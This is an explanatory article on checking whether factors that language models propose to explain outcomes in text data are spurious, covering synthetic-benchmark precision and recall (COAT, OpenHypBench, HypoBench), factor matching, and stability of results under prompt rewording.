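# Checking whether explanatory factors proposed by a language model are spurious when no ground truth exists

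## Measuring precision on data where the true factors are known

A language model can read a set of texts or images together with an outcome, such as a star rating or a diagnosis, and propose factors to explain the outcome. A factor is a named property with written criteria for its values. For example, the factor "aroma" might come with a rule for when a review counts as praising it. Some proposed factors are spurious, meaning they don't explain the outcome in the data at hand. In real data, the true factors are unknown, so evaluators cannot count the spurious ones. Instead, they create data from a list of factors they chose, run the method on it as usual, and compare the proposed factors with the list.

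The comparison gives precision, the share of reported factors that are true, and recall, the share of true factors that the method reports. Low precision on such data nearly disqualifies a method, because the evaluators wrote the true factors into the text, and factors are seldom so clear in real text. High precision is weaker evidence, and how much weaker depends mostly on how the evaluators made the data and compared the reported factors with the true ones.

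Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran a test of this kind on their own method, COAT (Causal representatiOn AssistanT), in *Discovery of the Hidden World with Large Language Models*. COAT works in rounds. One language model, the proposer, reads a few samples grouped by outcome and suggests factors. A second model, the annotator, gives every sample a value on each factor, usually −1, 0 or 1. A statistical procedure then keeps the factors that still carry information about the outcome once the other kept factors are known. It also selects the samples that the kept factors explain worst for the proposer to read in the next round.

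### Three counts and the scores made from them

COAT searches for the outcome's Markov blanket, the smallest set of factors such that, once their values are known, the other factors give no further information about the outcome. In a causal graph, the blanket consists of the outcome's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects.

The team's first benchmark, AppleGastronome, has a Markov blanket of five factors. Size, aroma and taste cause an apple's score, market potential is an effect of the score, and nutrition value is another cause of market potential. The team added a sixth factor, juiciness, as a decoy. It correlates with the score but adds no information about it once the other five are known. The team sampled a table of values from this structure and had GPT-4 write a review for each of its 200 rows. In GPT-4's instructions, a taste value of 1 meant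 that the apple was sweet, −1 that it was sour, and 0 that the reviewer did not care about taste.

Liu and colleagues sort whatever a method reports into three bins. MB counts the factors in the Markov blanket, so at most five here. NMB counts redundant factors, those associated with the outcome but outside the blanket, which here can only mean juiciness. OT counts unexpected factors, anything outside the six. Colour is their example of an OT factor, since the reviews hardly ever contain information about it. The scores follow directly:

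- precision = MB / (MB + NMB + OT)
- recall = MB / 5
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Take the row for GPT-3.5 when it saw sample reviews and had to reason step by step, with no statistical feedback. It averaged 5.00 MB, 1.00 NMB and 1.33 OT. Precision is 5 / 7.33, or 0.68. Recall is 5 / 5, or 1.00, and F1 comes to 0.81. (On some other rows the same sum lands a hundredth away from the printed figure, as one would expect if the authors averaged the precision of each run and did not divide the averaged counts.)

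With the same GPT-3.5, COAT's F1 is about the same, at 0.84, but it proposes an average of 3.67 true factors and no others. F1 doesn't distinguish between missing a factor and inventing one, so precision and the raw counts are more useful for detecting spurious factors. It also helps to look at NMB and OT separately, because a redundant factor (NMB) has a real association with the outcome, while an unexpected one (OT) may have no connection to the data.

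### COAT on apples and on shoulders

On AppleGastronome, GPT-4o proposed 4.00 unexpected factors on average, with a precision of 0.37, when it received only a description of the task and no reviews. COAT with GPT-4o had no unexpected factors and a precision of 1.00. COAT also had no unexpected factors with any of the other nine proposers tested, which ranged from LLaMA2-70b to Claude-3-Opus. Precision still varied, down to 0.83 for LLaMA2-70b, because some proposers kept juiciness.

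Liu and colleagues also ran a version that stops after one round, and it produced no unexpected factors with any of the ten proposers either, so the feedback loop does not explain their absence. On the apple data, the later rounds mostly helped to find more of the true factors. With GPT-4, recall rose from 0.60 to 0.80 while precision barely changed.

A result of zero unexpected factors is also weaker evidence when few factors were kept. The averages move in steps of a third, which suggests three runs per row. GPT-4 with COAT kept 4.33 factors per run, or about 13 in total. Finding zero unexpected factors out of 13 is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true rate as high as about 20%. The agreement among ten proposers narrows that range considerably, although all of them read reviews made from the same table.

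The results are less encouraging on the second benchmark, Neuropathic. It uses an existing medical dataset with a known causal graph on three levels: underlying pathology, nerve-root disorders, and symptoms. The outcome is impingement of the right shoulder. GPT-4 wrote 100 clinical notes that mention only symptoms, so the proposer has to infer the deeper causes from medical knowledge. The team did not use the annotator on this benchmark. After the proposer named its factors, the team took their values from outside the notes and ran the statistical tests on 1,000 rows of tabular data.

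COAT with GPT-4 found all 6 causal ancestors of the outcome (its direct and indirect causes) and kept 3 other factors, so its precision was 6/9, or 0.67. The table compares the GPT-4 results on the two benchmarks. The precision and recall for Neuropathic are calculated from the counts.

| GPT-4 as proposer | Apples: MB | NMB | OT | Precision | Recall | Neuropathic: ancestors | Others | Precision | Recall |
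|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No samples shown | 2.67 | 0.67 | 2.33 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 5 | 6 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| Samples, one round | 3.00 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Samples, step-by-step reasoning | 4.33 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 4 | 13 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| COAT | 4.00 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 6 | 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

On the shoulder data, the feedback loop raised recall but lowered precision. GPT-4 had proposed two true ancestors and no spurious factors after one round, and later rounds added four more ancestors and three spurious factors. COAT did not score above 0.75 on this benchmark with any of the six proposers.

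Part of the gap arises because the two benchmarks count different factors as true. The apple benchmark counts only the Markov blanket, while Neuropathic counts every causal ancestor, including indirect causes that may add no information once the direct ones are known. If shoulder impingement, being a symptom, has no effects in the graph, its blanket is just its direct causes. COAT with GPT-4 found three of those, and its precision under the apple benchmark's stricter rule would be 3 / 9. The "others" are also a different kind of error from colour in an apple review, because many non-causes in a body share a cause with the symptom and so correlate with it in the data. Liu and colleagues also report that several causal relations in the original graph do not show up in the data, which is a problem for any method that relies on statistical tests.

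The accuracy column in the published Neuropathic results is a poor guide to precision. COAT with GPT-4 scores 0.96 even though a third of the factors it kept were wrong, and the step-by-step run scores 0.81 with 13 false factors. Accuracy is high because it also counts every variable the method correctly left out, and the figures are consistent with a pool of nearly 80 candidates.

Without seeing any clinical notes, Mistral-Medium also named 6 ancestors and 3 others, the same result as COAT with GPT-4. When textbooks already cover the answer, a good score can come mostly from what the model remembers about medicine rather than from the notes.

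### Reviews by other writers

GPT-4 wrote the apple reviews and was also one of the proposers. A model might recover factors more easily from text in its own style, which would inflate the scores. In a later extension, Liu and colleagues checked this with three newer models: DeepSeek-V3-0324, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B. Each model wrote a new set of reviews from the same table, then served as proposer on all three sets, giving nine combinations.

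Precision was high in nearly all nine combinations of proposer and review writer, and often reached 1.00. GPT-OSS-120B was the best proposer on every model's reviews, including those the other two models had written themselves, with an F1 between 0.97 and 1.00. The redundant factor survived in two combinations, at an average of 0.33, or about one run in three. In both, the proposer was reading another model's reviews, but two runs are too few to support a conclusion.

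So a shared writing style does not explain the apple results, and the figures fit the paper's interpretation that performance depends mainly on the proposer. The study did not vary the rest of the design, since all three writers worked from the same table, with the same factors and the same instruction to express them. According to the extension, the writers also worked from each sample's score as well as its attributes. A writer who knows the score can let it affect the tone of the whole review. An annotator may then record that tone as a value for some factor, which creates an association that was not in the table.

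### Deciding whether a proposed factor is a known one

All these counts depend on someone being able to tell when a proposed factor is the same as a known one. A proposer rarely uses the evaluator's exact wording. It might write "flavour profile" where the list has "taste", or it might write "sensory appeal", which could mean taste, aroma or both.

Liu and colleagues match proposed factors to the true ones by meaning. This is quick with six familiar factors, but it can produce a false match when two factors share a name while their criteria sort the samples differently. It can also miss a match when two factors with unrelated names sort the samples identically.

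The alternative is to compare measured values. Xu, Liu and Ai (2026), in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, did this with summaries of US Congress bills that humans had already labeled by topic and subtopic. They assembled pairs of text collections that differed in known subtopics and used several methods to describe the differences. A language model then annotated held-out texts for each generated description. Xu and colleagues correlated these annotations with the annotations for the known differences, then used the Hungarian algorithm to match descriptions to known differences one-to-one with the best total correlation.

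Matching the most strongly correlated pair first can miss the assignment with the highest total correlation. Suppose "eating quality" correlates 0.8 with taste and 0.7 with aroma, while "sweetness" correlates 0.6 with taste and 0.1 with aroma. Taking the strongest pair first matches "eating quality" with taste and leaves "sweetness" with aroma, for a total of 0.9. Matching "sweetness" with taste and "eating quality" with aroma gives a total of 1.3, and most people would find that reading more sensible.

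This kind of assignment pairs items even when they don't match, so each pair needs checking. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 judge each pair as same, related or distinct, worth 1, 0.5 or 0, and averaged five such judgements. They also included an oracle row, which shows the ceiling, and a random row, which shows the score expected by chance. Other evaluators would do well to include both. When the two themes were equally common, the oracle scored 0.75 and random selection 0.28. When the relevant theme made up only 35% of the mix, random selection rose to 0.40, while a standard selection method that ignored the theme scored 0.38. Without the random row, that 0.38 would look like partial success. Their best method scored 0.73 on the same mix, close to the oracle's 0.74.

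Matching proposed factors to true ones by correlation can give credit to redundant factors. In the apple graph, juiciness is linked to taste, so a method that reports juiciness but misses taste could get credit for taste. An NMB error would then be counted as an MB success. To measure precision, an evaluator should set a minimum correlation for a match and also require the two factors to agree in meaning. These criteria usually disagree on few enough pairs for a person to read them.

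### Planted hypotheses in large tables

*Searching for What Matters* (2026), from researchers at Virginia Tech and Amazon, describes a much harder test than one with five factors and one trap. Its benchmark, OpenHypBench, has 351 planted hypotheses in 15 tasks drawn from census, e-commerce, education, finance and health data. For each task, the researchers kept the variable names and distributions from a real public dataset, replaced the causal structure with their own, and generated between 1 and 10 million new rows. Each task has 53 to 65 variables. Some are decoys, which have no effect on the outcome but can correlate with the true causes through a shared origin, and some are null.

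Each hypothesis in this benchmark must include the variables that matter, the form of the relationship, its direction, its size, and the population it holds for. One example is that a gap of more than 47 days since the last purchase raises the probability of losing a customer by six percentage points, for all customers. The evaluators keep the data-generating model hidden and use it to check each claim. They set the variables to the stated values, regenerate everything that depends on them, and measure how the outcome changes over 60,000 paired samples. A claimed effect counts as correct if it is within 10% of the measured one.

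The same researchers built HypAgent, a language-model agent that queries the data through code. It proposes a direction, tries it on a sample and refines it on the full table. It then removes the part of the outcome that the accepted hypothesis explains, so the next search covers what remains. HypAgent reached a precision of 0.47, a recall of 0.51 and an F1 of 0.49, compared with an F1 of 0.35 for the strongest competing method.

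More than half of the distinct hypotheses that HypAgent reported were therefore unsupported. In most failures, the system had found the right variable but got the shape of its effect or the conditions wrong. Many of those would pass under COAT's counting, since "recency" would match "recency" without any check of the 47 days. The gap between 0.47 and 1.00 is partly due to different definitions of a correct answer, and a precision figure means little without knowing which definition was used.

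HypoBench, a 2025 benchmark, sits between the two in difficulty. Evaluators can adjust the difficulty of its synthetic datasets. One family of 26 configurations varies the number of features, how deeply they interact, the noise in the outcome, and the number of distractors. According to HypoBench's *Evaluation Methods* page, the main score on this data is a discovery rate, which measures how well the generated hypotheses recover the known ones. As the tasks got harder, the best combinations of model and method recovered only 38.8% of the known hypotheses.

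That score is close to recall, so a method could score well by recovering every planted hypothesis while also proposing many spurious ones. The distractor setting is the useful part of HypoBench for checking spurious factors. An evaluator can hold the true factors fixed, add distractors step by step, and measure whether precision falls.

### Unexpected factors that are true

The precision calculation so far counts any reported factor that isn't on the list as false, which is safe only if the list is complete. Suppose a method reports eight factors, five match the list, and two of the other three are true but missing from it. Measured precision is 5 / 8, or 0.63, but true precision is 7 / 8, or 0.88. If the matching is sound, an incomplete list can only lower measured precision. Measured recall can be too high, because it leaves out true factors that both the list and the method missed.

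The list of true factors can be incomplete in synthetic text without anyone noticing. The evaluator controls the table, but a language model writes the prose and may add details. If it tends to describe well-rated apples as crisp, then texture does correlate with the score in those reviews, and labeling it OT would be unfair.

Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Action*, start from this problem. Their benchmark has 988 cases from six fields, including biomedicine, finance and accident investigation. Each case comes from an expert document with the conclusions removed, and the model has to suggest hypotheses worth pursuing. Zhong and colleagues argue that matching against the expert's own hypotheses undercounts valid ones the expert did not write down. Their evaluation framework, HypoEval, instead has a judge model compare two anonymous sets of hypotheses for the same case and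 pick the better one on grounding, insight, breadth and other criteria. The model judges every pair twice, with the order swapped, and a statistical model turns the verdicts into ratings.

The experts' hypotheses enter the contest as one more anonymous competitor. They came fourth, with a rating of 1590.5, behind Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 1654.0, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The judge could not have rated three models above the experts if the experts' reference list were the standard of correctness.

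This is good evidence against treating a reference list as complete, but poor evidence about whether a hypothesis is true, because the judge favors hypotheses that are well grounded and well argued, and a spurious factor can be both. HypoEval therefore cannot replace a precision count, but it does give a reason to inspect the OT bin before counting everything in it as false.

Synthetic data allows better checks on a proposed factor than asking a judge. OpenHypBench tests every proposal by intervention, including those that match nothing on the planted list, and counts the supported ones towards precision. *HypoSpace* (2025) uses problems small enough that the full set of admissible answers is known. Fixed programs check each proposal, for instance by simulating a proposed causal graph forward to see whether it reproduces the observations. Neither approach transfers easily to prose reviews,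 because nobody can enumerate everything a review might imply. A workable substitute is to have the writer produce new reviews in which only the unexpected factor changes, then see whether the method still reports that factor as explaining the score.

### When the figure carries over to real data

In COAT's own results, the same method with the same proposer had a precision of 0.93 on the apple benchmark but only 0.67 on the shoulder benchmark. Because precision varies this much between benchmarks, a figure measured on one cannot be assumed to hold on real data.

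Arithmetic accounts for some of this. Let s be the share of true factors among the candidates, w the chance that the statistical test keeps a true one, and a the chance that it keeps a false one. Then

precision = s·w / (s·w + (1 − s)·a)

Liu and colleagues set their test's threshold at 0.05, so a, the chance of keeping a spurious factor, is roughly 0.05 for a factor with no connection to the outcome. Assume w, the chance of keeping a true factor, is 0.8. If half the candidates are true, precision is 0.94. If one in ten is true, precision drops to 0.64 with the same test and annotator. The share of true candidates, s, varies widely in practice. GPT-4o's guesses about apples without any data were 37% true, while only 1 in 18 of LLaMA2-7b's guesses about the shoulder was a true ancestor. Nobody knows s for a new real dataset, so a benchmark's precision applies only to the extent that the benchmark's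 s matches the dataset's. Redundant factors lower precision further, because the test keeps them more than 5% of the time when noisy annotation hides what the true factors already explain.

The text also differs from real data. The apple reviews were written to express a handful of attributes, whereas real customers write about late deliveries and forget to mention the taste. Neuropathic takes its values from outside the notes, so it doesn't measure annotation errors, which may well be the largest source of error on real text.

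A qualifying test needs at least one dataset in which the obvious factor is false. Otherwise, a method can pass by ignoring the data and repeating common assumptions. For example, any model would predict that taste affects an apple's score. In another variant of the apple data, Liu and colleagues gave taste and score a hidden common cause, so their association no longer had the causal explanation one would assume. When asked for the direction of causation, a baseline that relied on the model's own reasoning was competitive where the structure agreed with common sense but did much worse where it did not. COAT held up better. AppleGastronome's factor list has also been public since 2024, and a newer model may have been trained on it, which is a good reason to build a new dataset with different factors.

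To make the test resemble the real task, the evaluator can borrow from OpenHypBench and start with the real dataset's variables and distributions, then plant a structure that includes redundant and irrelevant factors. The writer can use real texts as style samples and imitate what they leave out. The method should run with the same proposer, annotator, threshold and prompt template that it will use later, since precision measured with one prompt wording may not hold for another. It is better to test several structures, each with more distractors and weaker effects than the last. The lowest precision among them is a safer guide to real data than the average, because nobody knows which structure the real data resembles.

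## Changing the prompt and seeing which factors remain

Without a list of true factors, an evaluator can still run the method several times with prompts that ask for the same thing and see which factors come back. If a factor appears with one prompt layout but not another, the layout probably influenced the result. The test is easy to run and needs no specialist knowledge. However, a language model has the same prior knowledge whatever the prompt, so a false factor that comes from it can turn up every time. The test is therefore better at identifying factors that depend on the prompt than at showing that stable factors are real.

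### Choosing changes that should not matter

Each change should keep the request's meaning the same. An evaluator can put the instructions before or after the samples, replace markdown headings with plain ones, paraphrase the instructions, shuffle the samples, draw different samples from the same data, change the random seed, or switch to another proposer.

The meaning of a lost factor depends on what changed. If "aroma" disappears when the headings are put in square brackets, the loss counts against the factor, because the model received the same reviews. If it disappears after a new draw of samples, the new samples may not mention aroma. Another proposer model has different prior knowledge, so results from different models belong in a separate comparison. Changing one thing at a time at first makes it possible to tell which change removed the factor.

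*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), which tests language models that grade text, is stricter and limits prompt changes to typos, extra line breaks and synonyms. It treats a prompt with reordered parts or rewritten sentences as a new measuring instrument that needs its own assessment. That is sensible for a grading scale but less convincing for factors, because a claim that aroma explains the ratings is about the reviews, and a second reasonable prompt ought to lead to the same finding. An evaluator can use both kinds of change and report the results separately.

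Paraphrases need the most care. Answers to "What do customers care about?" can include anything customers mention, whether or not it is related to the rating, so the question is not equivalent to "Which factors explain the rating?", even though the two look interchangeable. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) report in *JudgeSense* that an error of this kind spoiled the first version of their benchmark for language-model judges. One template reversed the meaning of the answers, so perfectly consistent judges appeared to disagree with themselves. For the rebuilt benchmark, they check that both templates in a pair request the same set of answers and that neither inverts the question. They concede that these checks cannot prove that two instructions ask for the same judgement.

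A similarity score can't establish that reworded prompts give the same instructions either. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), paraphrased grading prompts had similarity scores of 0.92 to 0.95, but agreement between the resulting verdicts ranged from 0.0 to 0.7, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. More similar prompts did not produce more consistent verdicts. A practical alternative is for someone who hasn't seen the results to read all the templates side by side and write down what each one instructs the model to do.

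### Repeating the unchanged prompt

Language models often give different answers to the same prompt. Unless the evaluator measures this variation, it will look like an effect of changing the wording.

Bellibatlu and colleagues measure the effect of rewording by giving each item to the same judge four times, twice with template A and twice with template B, a reworded version. They then subtract the judge's agreement with itself on the repeated prompt from its agreement across the two wordings. When Claude Haiku rated summaries for coherence from 1 to 5, it gave the same rating 99.8% of the time on a repeat and 79.2% of the time after rewording, so rewording lowered agreement by about 21 percentage points.

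The subtraction can make a very noisy model look robust to rewording. One DeepSeek setup gave the same rating 63.0% of the time when the coherence prompt was repeated and 62.8% of the time when it was reworded. The difference is almost zero, but the judge changed more than a third of its ratings even when the prompt stayed the same. The team therefore draws no conclusion about any judge whose self-agreement on a task falls below 90%.

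If two runs of the same prompt share only half their factors, comparing templates will reveal little about the effect of wording. Running each template several times and keeping the factors that most runs agree on removes some of the noise, but it does not remove a real effect of wording. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two models judged ten questions 20 times each under two equivalent templates. The majority verdict changed with the template on two of the ten questions for GPT-4o-mini and on three for GPT-4.1-mini. Ten questions are too few to estimate reliably how often this happens.

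### Matching factors across runs

Factors from different runs need to be matched by both meaning and measured values, as they are when compared with a list of known factors. It is best to pool the factors from all runs, hide which template produced each one, and sort them into groups using a written definition.

Without the definition, groups tend to combine different factors. "Sweetness" matches "taste", "taste" matches "eating quality", and "eating quality" matches "crispness", so sweetness and crispness end up in the same group even though they are different factors. This loose matching makes the method look more stable than it is.

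### A worked example with five templates

Suppose a team wants to explain the ratings in real apple reviews. It runs the method once with each of five prompt templates, and every run keeps four factors.

| Factor | Original | Instructions first | No markdown | Paraphrase | Samples shuffled | Selection frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept | 5/5 |
| Aroma | kept | kept | kept | kept | – | 4/5 |
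| Size | kept | kept | – | kept | kept | 4/5 |
| Freshness | kept | – | kept | kept | kept | 4/5 |
| Price | – | kept | – | – | kept | 2/5 |
| Packaging | – | – | kept | – | – | 1/5 |

The proposer also listed colour, variety, origin and delivery in some runs, bringing the total to ten candidates, but the statistical step rejected these four each time.

Selection frequency is the most useful figure for judging a single factor, but five runs give only a rough estimate of it. Even taste, which was selected in all five runs, could have a long-run selection rate as low as 55% at the 95% confidence level.

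To judge the whole set, the team can compare the runs in pairs. On average, two runs share 2.9 of their four factors. The average Jaccard index, which is the number of shared factors divided by the number of distinct factors in the two runs together, is 0.59. Whether that is high depends on how many candidate factors there were, because random picks from a small pool also overlap. Picking four factors at random from ten would give an average index of 0.27, but picking four from six would give 0.52.

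*On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms* (Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown, 2018) presents a measure that corrects for this. It lists five properties that a stability measure should have: it should work when runs keep different numbers of factors, fall as selection becomes more variable, stay within fixed limits, reach its maximum only when all runs agree exactly, and average zero when selection is random. None of the 15 existing measures the paper reviews has all five.

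Their own measure starts from the variance of each factor's selection. With M runs and a selection frequency of f, the variance is

v = M / (M − 1) × f × (1 − f)

A factor that every run keeps, or that every run rejects, has a variance of zero. If d is the number of candidates and k is the average number kept, then

stability = 1 − (average of v over all d candidates) / (k/d × (1 − k/d))

The denominator is the variance that random selection would produce. In the example, the variances are 0 for taste and the four rejected candidates, 0.2 each for aroma, size, freshness and packaging, and 0.3 for price. They add up to 1.1, so the average across the ten candidates is 0.11. Random selection would give 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so stability is 1 − 0.11/0.24, or about 0.54.

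Nogueira and colleagues prove that this equals Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement between raters, if each run is treated as a rater that marks each factor as present or absent. They use the usual scale for kappa, on which values below 0.40 are poor and those above 0.75 are excellent. The scale is a convention for judging agreement and does not measure how many of the factors are true.

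The stability measure assumes a fixed list of candidates, but a language model makes up the list as it goes. If the team counted only the six factors that some run kept, stability would drop from 0.54 to 0.18. If it padded the list to 100 with factors that no run would keep, stability would rise to 0.71. A sensible rule is to count every distinct factor the proposer suggested in any run and to report that count. The average overlap, 2.9 out of four, doesn't depend on the length of the list and should appear next to the stability score.

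The team also needs the baseline, so it runs the original prompt five more times. Suppose taste, aroma and freshness appear in every run, size in four and price in one. With the same ten candidates, stability is 0.83, so changing the template lowers it by about 0.29. If the repeated prompt had also scored 0.54, there would be no sign of a wording effect.

Nogueira and colleagues also give a confidence interval and a test for comparing two stability scores. The approximate 95% interval for the five templates runs from 0.37 (poor) to 0.72 (nearly excellent). The test statistic for the difference between 0.83 and 0.54 is 2.3, just above the usual cutoff of 1.96. Both results rely on an approximation meant for large samples, and five runs is a small sample. The formulas also treat the runs as random draws, but the team chose its templates by hand. Ten or more runs for each score would be a better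 basis for a decision.

### COAT's template test

Liu and colleagues tested COAT with a different prompt template on the apple benchmark, and report the test in an appendix to the second version of their paper. The original prompt shows the samples first, then gives the task and the format instructions, under markdown headings. The changed prompt puts the samples last and uses bracketed labels instead of markdown. The team ran three COAT rounds, as in the original experiments.

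GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each kept four of the five true factors, and Mistral-Medium kept three. No model kept the redundant factor (juiciness) or any unexpected factor, so precision was 1.00 for all three. Liu and colleagues conclude that COAT is robust to the choice of template.

The claim does not hold for Mistral-Medium's recall, which was 0.93 with the original template and 0.60 with the new one. If the original figure is an average of three runs, as the published numbers suggest, those runs must have found five, five and four of the five true factors, since no other combination averages 0.93. The run with the new template found three, fewer than any of the original runs. Mistral-Medium also found three after one round with the original template, so the feedback rounds may have stopped helping, though that is only a guess from one run.

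COAT's theory gives a reason to expect this kind of damage. Liu and colleagues describe a proposer with two numbers, where p is the chance that a round produces a factor with new information about the outcome, and C is the share of the remaining information that such a factor accounts for. After t rounds, roughly (1 − C)^(t × p) of the information is still unexplained. A template that suits the model badly lowers p, so more factors are missed. With C at 0.2, close to what the team measured for most models, 59% of the information is unexplained after three rounds when p is 0.8, and 77% when p is 0.4. Neither p nor C measures how often a false factor gets through, so the theory doesn't support the claim about precision.

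That claim rests on 11 factors, none of which were errors. Even if the 11 were independent, the true error rate could be as high as 24% at the 95% level. They are not really independent, because factors from the same run pass through the same statistical test on the same annotations. If we count whole runs instead, none of the three contained an error, which is compatible with errors in up to 63% of runs.

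The test also has little room to show an improvement or a decline, because COAT had no unexpected factors with the original template and the statistical step rejects most unsupported factors however the prompt is arranged. A prompt that made the proposer suggest twice as many spurious factors could produce the same final counts. To detect that, an evaluator should save the factors suggested before the statistical step and compute stability for the lists before and after it.

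The published results give only counts, in one row per model, with no measure of spread. GPT-4's four factors under the new template might not be the same four it kept before, and the three models' sets could have as few as one true factor in common. Another experiment in the same appendix suggests how large the spread might be. To choose the samples for the next round, COAT first sorts the data into clusters of similar samples. Liu and colleagues fixed the number of clusters at two, and GPT-4 then averaged 3.67 true factors with a standard deviation of 1.53. For three runs, only counts of two, four and five fit those figures. If one setup can vary that much, a single run per model can't show whether a change in the results comes from the template or from ordinary variation. This applies to Mistral-Medium's decline as well as to the good results.

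A stronger version would run each of five templates three times per model and list the factors by name. At four factors per run, that is 60 factors per model. Zero errors among 60 would lower the upper bound on the error rate to about 5%, although dependence between factors would still make that optimistic.

### Whether scoring creates the instability

Researchers disagree about how sensitive language models are to prompts in the first place. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 when the team scored it by the probabilities the model assigned to the answer options. The standard deviation across templates was 0.28. When another language model read the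 answers and decided whether they were correct, it fell to 0.005. (The paper gives the range under this second method as 0.17, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation; 0.017 would fit.)

For mathematics problems, the researchers also scored answers with software that recognises equivalent expressions, and the models' rankings were about as stable as with a language-model judge. Both methods help because they accept different ways of writing the same answer.

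This argument is strong, and it also applies to factors. If an evaluator matches factor names too literally, part of the measured instability will come from matching errors. Before concluding that a prompt change removed a factor, the evaluator should check whether it is still there under another name.

But the same study also has evidence that something besides scoring changes. Human graders checked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On 73% of the questions overall, every template gave the same result, right or wrong. On the hardest questions, which were graduate-level science, the share was only 52%. Hua and colleagues interpret these figures as a sign that templates matter little. This is partly reasonable, because agreement among all 12 is a demanding standard. If each template had an independent 5% chance of producing a deviating result, all 12 would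 agree on only 54% of questions. Still, about half of the science questions changed from right to wrong, or the reverse, under at least one template, even though the researchers had turned off random sampling.

Average accuracy can stay constant while individual answers change, because gains and losses cancel out. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* suggests that this may reconcile its findings with earlier reports of robustness. For factor discovery, the individual results matter. Someone who plans to act on "aroma" needs to know whether that factor remains when the template changes, and they can't infer this from the fact that every template yields four factors.

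Bellibatlu and colleagues add that a judge that hides other models' sensitivity to prompt wording may itself be sensitive to it. They tested 25 judges on four tasks and allowed only a few fixed answers, so the results couldn't be explained by how strictly the output was read. After subtracting ordinary variation, they found that rewording the prompt reduced agreement by an average of 18 percentage points for coherence ratings, 6 for factual correctness, 5 for choosing the preferred response, and 3 for choosing the more relevant passage. When they accounted for similarities between models from the same company, only the effects on coherence and factual correctness were clearly above their threshold for practical importance.

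Rating on a scale was the least stable task, and COAT's annotator does something similar when it scores each review −1, 0 or 1. An evaluator should therefore vary the annotator's prompt as well as the proposer's, in separate runs. If both change at once and a factor vanishes, the evaluator can't tell whether the proposer missed it or the new annotations no longer correlate with the outcome.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 50 open models in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* and found less sensitivity in larger models, in models with supervised fine-tuning, and when the prompt included worked examples. But Bellibatlu and colleagues found that size did not predict a judge's stability within a single model family, so choosing the largest model does not guarantee stability.

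Text unrelated to the task can also change a model's answers. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for instructions about tone, persona or ritual that contained no task vocabulary and no advice on solving the task. With the best of these, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 73% on seven benchmarks, compared with 60% for a standard step-by-step reasoning prompt and 68% for a method that optimises the prompt for each task. Other irrelevant prompts made models favour the first answer option or answer arithmetic problems with even numbers.

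These prompts came from a search over dozens of candidates, so an irrelevant sentence picked at random would probably have much less effect. An analyst looking for factors can run a similar search by accident, because rewriting the prompt until the factors look plausible may select wording that steers the model toward them. Small variations on the final prompt would then produce similar factors, since they all keep that wording. It is safer to write the five templates before seeing any factors, and to give at least one of them a different persona and opening.

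### False factors that stay and true factors that disappear

A false factor can survive every rewording for more than one reason. The simplest is that the model already expects it from prior knowledge. Most people would expect colour to affect an apple's rating, and so would most models, because the link appears in their training data. The unexpected factors that GPT-4o proposed without seeing any reviews are an example. Rewording the instructions doesn't change this kind of expectation, and a more stable model may even repeat it more consistently.

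The statistical step should remove colour if the reviews contain no information about it. But every template uses the same reviews. If the few reviews that mention a red apple happen to have high ratings, colour will pass whenever the proposer suggests it and the annotator reads the reviews in the same way. Colour could then pass under all five templates because of a single coincidence. Resampling the data addresses this problem, and runs without the real data help expose factors that come from prior knowledge.

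Annotation errors can persist for the same reason. An annotator that mislabels an enthusiastic tone as praise of the aroma will probably do so under all five proposer templates.

True factors can be unstable simply because the proposer sees few samples. COAT shows it three samples from each outcome group, which makes nine reviews when there are three groups. If one review in ten mentions packaging, there is a 39% chance that none of the nine mentions it, and the proposer then has to guess the factor or wait for a later round. Showing more samples, or combining the proposals from several draws, is better than discarding the factor.

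Overlap between factors can also make them appear in only some runs. If freshness and crispness are both true factors but nearly always occur together in the reviews, whichever one the method accepts first leaves little for the other to explain. Each may then appear in about half the runs and look unreliable, even though every run contains one of them. An evaluator can spot this by checking whether two unstable factors replace each other across runs and correlate strongly in the annotated data. If they do, reporting them as a pair is fairer.

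In the worked example, price appeared in only two of five runs, which isn't enough evidence to call it spurious. The next step is to check whether, in the other three runs, the proposer never suggested price or the statistical step rejected it. Rejection in some runs but not others would mean that whether the method keeps price depends on which other factors it has already kept, which is a reason to test price separately.

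### Prompts that expose contradictions

Besides paraphrasing a question and checking for the same answer, one can ask different questions whose answers should be consistent and look for contradictions. Sng, Zhang and Mueller (2024), in *A Novel Approach to Eliminating Hallucinations in Large Language Model-Assisted Causal Discovery*, used this approach to audit causal links. They started from a graph that a standard algorithm had produced from data, with 18 links between nine variables related to life expectancy.

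For each link between two variables, A and B, the researchers asked a model to rate ten statements from 1 to 4. Two were general: changing A causes a change in B, and changing B causes a change in A. The other eight covered every combination of higher and lower values in both directions, such as "higher A causes lower B". The researchers inferred which variable, if either, was the cause, first from the general ratings and then from the specific ones. If the two conclusions conflicted, they counted the result as a hallucination.

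Across six models and 18 links, half of the 108 results were contradictory. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro had the lowest rate, at 27.8%, and GPT-3.5 had the highest, at 72.2%. All six models contradicted themselves on one of the links.

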